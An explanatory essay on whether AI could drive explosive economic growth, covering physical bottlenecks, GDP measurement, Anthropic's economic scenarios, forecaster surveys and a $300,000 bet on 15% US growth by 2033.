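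Delays matter more as growth gets faster. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that the world's stock of robots would have to double between one and five times to halve the cost of a robot, and that this would double the stock's growth rate. If each halving took three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. An accelerating software loop would also fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time.

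Construction time prevents this. If new capital takes *τ* years to come into use, growth follows

*g* × e^(*g* × *τ*) = *A*

where *A* is what a unit of capital produces each year after wear. With *A* at 0.8 and a delay of six months, capital doubles every 14 months. If machines became ten times as productive and the delay stayed the same, capital would double every 3.5 months, which is only four times as fast. Without any delay it would double every month. An AI that invents much better machines therefore gains much less if it can't also shorten construction.

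### Land, energy, minerals and permits

Energy is the tightest physical limit in Binder's tables. Quadrupling the stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal to fuel further growth would do catastrophic damage to the climate. If the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, it would double every 18 months instead of every 11 months, not counting construction delays. Four hours of storage won't last a winter night, so an economy with reliable solar power would probably grow even more slowly.

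Better designs might remove much of this limit. Binder sketches a solar power system with very thin panels that last a year instead of 25. Within about ten days, it could generate as much energy as it took to make, and energy supply could double in weeks. The design depends on abundant robot labour and on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale.

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Anson Ho call this the only public example they could find of a kind of research they want more of. They accept that AI could become far better than human experts very quickly, but they find that work on how hard particular technologies would be to build is missing. They propose choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what machines those workers control, and then estimating how long the job would take. Such work has succeeded before,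 as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Denain and Ho admit that they chose only successful examples. A calculation like Tsiolkovsky's can also show that a design is possible without showing when anyone will build it.

Minerals matter less than energy, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper is the metal most likely to limit growth. Mined ore now contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900, and an economy ten times larger would need about three times as much mining equipment per tonne. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment if the parts are made slightly larger.

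Repeated doubling of solar-powered production would use up land quickly. By Binder's figures, solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. That is a little over eight doublings, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all that land within nine years. Well before then, people would have to decide how much land they were willing to give up.

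Binder's fastest estimates also assume that companies spend no time waiting for permits. Binder argues that regulation could slow robots but not stop them, because governments would compete for the industry. The argument is stronger for factories, whose products cross borders, than for hospitals and power lines. But competition works only after some government has allowed a large robot industry to grow, and that industry would still need local permits for its mines and power lines.

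### If physical work stays expensive to automate

Binder assumes that replacing a manual worker takes no more compute than replacing an office worker. That may be wrong, since computers beat the best human chess players decades before they could fold laundry, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds this pattern to Restrepo's model, in which compute eventually does all the work that growth depends on.

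In Bara's numerical example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and matching an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as matching an hour of cognitive work. Compute grows about 22% a year. After 11.5 years it can automate all the cognitive work, and labour's share of income falls from 100% to 50%. The share stays there until year 92, when compute can also do all the physical work, and then falls to zero. Labour keeps a share permanently only if no amount of compute can do some essential physical task, or if compute stops growing.

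Output can grow quickly even if labour keeps a lasting share of income. In this example, output grows about 10% a year while people do the physical work, because compute is growing. That result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two kinds of work. If the elasticity were below 1, physical work would hold growth back more and more.

The 92-year estimate also depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute kept growing at that pace, Bara's physical work would be automatable after 20 years.

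Bara and Binder disagree most about how much compute a robot needs. Bara's figure for an hour of physical work is about 280 times Binder's. At Bara's figure, the server that replaces 130 workers in Binder's calculation would replace less than one, and replacing each worker would take about $900,000 of computing equipment. Neither figure comes from measuring robots at work. Binder uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and Bara calls the example's parameters rough estimates. A software-only acceleration could matter most for physical production by reducing the compute robots need. If algorithms for controlling robots became a thousand times more efficient, Bara's cost would drop below Binder's without any new chips.

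### What companies are building now

Robot numbers have grown much more slowly than these models require. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's robot stock last took six years to double. They estimate that robots able to build robots could double in number in about one year. They expect physical production to accelerate later and more slowly than AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model almost immediately, but would need years to make millions of robots. Robot prices are falling, however. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Epoch AI has estimated that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

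AI might raise physical output before robots arrive by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a gain of about tenfold, from doubling each worker's productivity, tripling that of organisations, and doubling the number of manual workers as office staff change jobs. This looks too high, because the tripling is based on large gaps between the best firms and the average, and much of those gaps may have little to do with management. Binder uses data in which the best tenth of American plants produce at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and expects AI to close only about a third of the difference. Still, both analyses expect the early boom to need many people, and Binder thinks factories might employ more at first.

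Data centres show how fast companies can build when they have enough money. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build and bring into operation. In May 2026, Quartz reported that five sites of at least a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear power station, were due to open that year. xAI was aiming to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

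That pace resembles Binder's, but it is weak evidence that a whole economy could grow as fast. Data centres are still a small industry and can grow by taking workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts of data centres would use about 5% of America's average electricity supply and 90% of Britain's. If their demand doubled every ten months from that 5%, it would equal the entire American supply in about three and a half years. The industry can keep up its pace only if power companies start building much faster.

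Chip shortages could delay these projects, as could electricity shortages, because a company that finishes the building early still has to wait for the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a gigawatt of servers at about $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware.

So far, better software does not seem to explain why some projects are faster than others. Builders have access to much the same AI tools, yet their construction times differ about threefold. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, tracked 138 data centres due to open in 2025 and concluded that the construction method mattered more than the builder. AI can draw up plans, order parts and prepare permit applications, and robots could work through the night, but neither can make concrete harden much faster, and a new chip factory still needs time to bring its error rate down.

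The gains from shorter delays would still be large. In Binder's model of the transition, with half of output saved, cutting the average delay from a year to six months reduces the time to the first doubling of energy output from 5.8 years to 4.3. But a new 50-megawatt data centre waits about eight years for a grid connection in London and ten in Amsterdam, according to Archdesk, a construction software company citing the property firm JLL. AI could help engineers plan the new lines and substations, but customers can't connect until a utility has built them.

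## What GDP would show, and what forecasters are betting on

Nearly every forecast in this debate is about real GDP, and most people would look there for the effect if AI companies automated their own research or robots began building robots. How much of the effect they found would depend on how statisticians add up different kinds of output.

### How statisticians average growth

Tonnes of steel and hours of nursing have no common unit, so statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of every good, weighted by its share of spending. If haircuts take 1% of spending and people get 10% more of them, haircuts add 0.1 percentage points to growth.

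If goods whose output doubles every year take 5% of spending, and everything else grows 2% a year, the doubling goods add 5 points to growth and the rest adds 1.9, for a total of 6.9%. If the doubling goods' share later falls to 1%, they add only 1 point, and growth drops to about 3%. Their output still doubles every year, but they have become so cheap that they take a smaller share of spending. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, that share would fall from 5% to 1% in about two and a half years, while output of the goods rose more than fivefold.

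Total growth weights each sector's growth by its share of spending, so Imas's claim about spending bears on the dispute over growth. In the household example, human services rose from 20% to 56% of spending. If machine-made goods grew 20% a year and human services 1%, that shift would cut total growth from about 16% to 9%, even though machine-made goods grew as fast as before. A shift in spending toward human services can therefore slow measured growth without holding back the production of anything else.

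### When GDP and prosperity separate

Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that a future with faster GDP growth is often not the one in which people are better off. In one example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music. But as food becomes abundant, they value extra food less and spend a larger share of their money on music. Once half of spending goes to music, GDP grows 3% a year, and the rate keeps falling towards 1%.

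If the quartets then disbanded, GDP would fall again and end up lower than in an economy that had never had any music, even though people in both would have the same amount of food. Real GDP therefore depends on the order in which things happened as well as on what people can buy now.

New goods can reduce growth in this way for two reasons. First, researchers who work on more goods have less time for each. If a fixed team can raise the output of one good by 5% a year, or of five goods by 1% each, the economy with five goods offers more variety and grows a fifth as fast. Second, makers learn by producing, and the maker of a prototype has had little practice. But some new goods grow faster than old ones, as semiconductors have, so new goods do not always lower average growth.

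In Trammell's most extreme example, total growth never changes, even as one good after another becomes free and unlimited, because by then people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce. The market for books is similar. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, so nobody spends money on more of them, and readers buy new books instead. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

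GDP can also grow quickly for reasons that make people worse off. In the first example, a government could bring growth back to 5% by banning string quartets. If unspoilt beaches or paid human company held growth down after machines had made everything else abundant, a government could raise growth by banning beach rentals and human labour.

Trammell accepts that people in countries with higher GDP usually live better, and that most countries become better off as their GDP grows over decades. But Trammell objects to using GDP to compare possible futures. It would be a reliable guide for that only if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every income. The second condition fails if richer people spend a larger share on human services, so anyone who accepts Imas's income effect has a reason to distrust GDP as a measure of progress.

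Many better-known faults in GDP are easier to correct. For example, free software adds little to GDP, but economists can estimate its value by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up for a month. Such surveys would not help with the quartets, because listeners already pay full price.

Trammell still thinks growth could become very fast, because if robots did all the work, the economy could grow as fast as they could copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell takes this as a lower limit on how fast machines might eventually multiply. But Trammell also sees a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land, historical objects or "the human touch", will hold GDP growth below ten times today's rate. Even if nothing does, Trammell sees a one in four chance that growth will never exceed that rate. Together, these estimates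 imply a roughly even chance that growth ever passes the threshold that Clancy and Besiroglu called explosive.

For some questions, other measures would be more useful than GDP. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how fast people are using up natural resources. To see how well off they are, economists could combine interest rates with what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

### The forecasts

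*AI's phony war?* (Faster, Please!) reports official and Wall Street projections that are close to the growth of recent decades. Moll and Imas collect much higher figures from people who work in AI, and *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports another from Elon Musk.

| Source | Growth per year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | Under 2% | Projections for the next decade |
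| Goldman Sachs | Just over 2% | One of the most optimistic bank projections |
| Elon Musk | Over 4% | The United States in 2027 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | A reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | What AI could bring |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more | What the decade ahead could bring |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | "Doublings" | The 2030s |

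Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year. Douglas's word would also fit two doublings in ten years, or about 15% a year.

Double-digit growth has happened before, mostly in poor countries adopting technology from richer ones. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle compares 15% growth to China's over a quarter of a century, and notes that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Her main criticism is that economists studying AI mostly ask how much it will raise productivity, and rarely what people will want the extra output for.

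In The Korea Times, an Oxford-based economist dismisses Amodei's figure by arguing that AI will mainly help manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American economy. Doubling productivity there would raise total output by "only 20 percent". But a 20% rise would add 1.8 points a year to growth if it took ten years, nearly doubling the usual rate, and 3.7 points a year if it took five. To dismiss the figure, the economist would also have to argue that the gain would take decades or that AI could not spread to other work.

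### Anthropic's three scenarios

Amodei's own company has published economic scenarios, of which only the most extreme reaches his range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030. It assumes that AI can affect the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, but not the work of anyone else, such as electricians.

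| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

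Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median respondent's answers implied growth of 5.3% in 2030, and those of the middle half of respondents implied between 3% and 10%. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible.

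Self-improving software has almost no direct effect on growth in the model. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some ways that research and automation speed each other up. Anthropic nevertheless says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Self-improvement would explain how AI became able to do so much office work by 2030, an ability the model takes as given.

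Much of the extra output comes from investment. The extreme scenario has 56% more capital than an economy without AI. If investors were slower to respond to higher returns, GDP would be 21% above its normal path instead of 32%. If they supplied all the capital companies wanted at today's return, it would be 43% above.

Part of Imas's forecast also comes true in the extreme scenario. Employment moves towards jobs that AI can't do, where wages end up 34% higher than they would otherwise have been, while office workers' wages end up 11.5% lower. But nurses and electricians gain because the model assumes that AI cannot do physical work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics, not because buyers prefer people.

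The scenarios also depend on how widely companies use AI. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the technology would keep improving very fast but spread through the economy more slowly than people think. He accepts the technologists' view of AI progress and much of the economists' view of adoption.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

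Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit rates. They can produce an explosion by putting innocuous-looking numbers into an undergraduate textbook model. They also expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly. But they think growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, because five assumptions would all have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
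2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of moving to relational goods, "messy" jobs, scarce physical inputs or anything else that still needs people.
3. Someone buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The second assumption includes both Imas's argument about human services and Jones and Tonetti's weak links. It also matters most in the averaging formula, because machines can't raise growth much if their products make up a small share of spending.

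Double-digit growth may not require all five assumptions. In Binder's calculation, robots double the economy within about two years using 2017 production methods, with no improvement in technology. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15.4% growth with very little help from AI research. The fifth assumption seems necessary only if robots continue to perform poorly or growth has to last for decades.

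The fourth matters less than the others unless the damage keeps growing. In an economy that would otherwise grow 12% a year, a cyberattack that destroyed 2% of output would reduce that year's growth to just under 10%. Growth would return to 12% the next year even if attacks kept destroying 2% of output. To keep growth below 10%, the share destroyed would have to rise by about 2 percentage points every year.

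An outcome becomes less likely as it depends on more assumptions. If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance that all held would be 17%. They are probably not independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would also help companies automate offices and find security flaws before attackers did. That would make the combined chance higher than 17%.

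Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders expect too much because they extrapolate from their own workplaces to the rest of the economy. They add that insiders may engage in motivated reasoning or find the mathematics of growth theory seductive.

### Why arguments rarely change anyone's mind

Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, gives a more even-handed explanation in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Clancy thinks the two sides start from different beliefs, formed over a lifetime by evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI, and that the arguments about AI are too weak to change them. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep whichever view they already held.

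In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 people with excellent forecasting records and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median forecaster answered 5% and the median expert 25%. The participants then read one another's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, and their forecasts still did not converge.

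Forecasters who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the future if they start from different probabilities. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, someone who gave explosive growth a 2.5% chance should move to about 5%, and someone who gave it 25% should move to 40%. For the first person to reach 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely in the explosive world.

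A more recent survey suggests that economists and AI experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the responses of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. According to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the four groups gave fairly similar odds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They expected moderate progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth. Assuming rapid progress, only respondents from the AI industry expected growth above 4%. Klement suspects that they were partly promoting their own business.

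Clancy concludes that neither side has had good reason to change its mind. Measurements provide more reason to do so than arguments. If an AI company's pace of progress doubled again, economists who thought this impossible would learn something. But the survey shows that many of them would still expect moderate growth after conceding the point about AI.

### The $300,000 bet

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll 2026) sets out the terms.

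| Backing fast growth | Stake | Betting against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The two sides agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. They will use official American figures and adjust the payments for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

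The bet would be fair if the chance of fast growth were 20%. MacAskill, for example, would then have a one-in-five chance of winning $40,000 and a four-in-five chance of losing $10,000, for an expected gain of zero. Backing fast growth makes financial sense for anyone who thinks the chance is above 20%, and betting against it does for anyone who thinks it is lower. If Moll believed the chance was 2%, Moll would expect to gain about $9,000. Only five people had to agree on the odds, so they do not show what most economists or AI researchers believe. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* would favor Moll's side of the bet.

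The odds bettors will accept also depend on how much they would value the winnings. If 15% growth made the fast-growth bettors much richer anyway, an extra $40,000 would matter less to them, so they would want to be more than 20% confident of winning before accepting the bet. This matters little for MacAskill, whose winnings go to charity.

MacAskill, who is betting on fast growth, would win under Anthropic's extreme scenario, because its 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equal to ordinary growth of about 16.6%. Moll would win under the substantial scenario. Moll would also win if the economy grew 8% a year, which is about four times the usual rate and would double the economy in nine years. A win for Moll would therefore be consistent with a very large economic effect from AI. A win for MacAskill would not show that self-improving software caused the growth, because a surge in robot production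 would count equally.

### The American economy in 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the pace lasted a year. The actual rise over the three months was 1.1%. GDP per person would have to grow about 3.6% in each of four consecutive quarters to meet the terms of the bet.

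One strong quarter is poor evidence of a lasting change. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports growth of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and only 0.5% in the fourth. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), published in October, put growth in this year's third quarter at 3.4%, but that estimate has already changed. Part of the increase came from investment in software, mainly because another agency had revised its software prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software, and real GDP rises.

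AI did contribute to the growth. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics said it reflected "the continuation of the rampant AI boom", and expected growth next year to rely increasingly on investment in AI and defence. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting this investment, while understating the productivity gains that spread to other companies. An investment boom would occur whether AI led to a successful software explosion, was adopted gradually, or proved to be a bubble.

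Productivity is a better test of whether AI is helping companies produce more. If AI had already transformed work across the economy, output per hour should be growing much faster than usual. But slow productivity growth would not prove AI useless. The companies adopting it fastest may be too small a part of the economy to affect the figure, and others may still be paying for training and reorganisation without yet seeing a gain.

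Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total that the economy earns. This share leaves out what self-employed people earn by working, and the total includes sales and similar taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. The figure therefore does not mean that the labour share has fallen from 60% to 50%. If the self-employed earned 5% of the total from their work and those taxes took 7%, workers would receive about 59% of what remained.

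A fall in employees' share of national income would fit both claims. Imas expects that workers as a group may receive a smaller share even if human services grow, and those who expect AI to replace workers also predict a fall. To tell the claims apart, economists would need to know where the remaining pay goes, and whether buyers prefer people or have no machine that can do the job.

Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. Korinek and colleagues note that AI has so far had fairly muted effects on the labour market, although its use has grown quickly. This fits both their modest scenario and the first years of their extreme one. Chivers (2026) notes in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that many economists blame high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates.

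Both sides could cite a clear AI-driven fall in office jobs as support. Imas would expect workers to move from jobs that machines can do into jobs where buyers want a person, and Anthropic's extreme scenario has office employment falling by more than a fifth by 2030. Growth in jobs outside offices would not show that people were spending more on human services, because those jobs also include building data centres and driving lorries.

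National figures also can't show how quickly AI software is improving itself. A company could double its pace of research for a year before releasing the resulting models, and its customers could need several more years to reorganise around them. Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes after 2027, so an economy on its way to 2.4% growth and one on its way to 15.4% would look much the same at the end of 2026.
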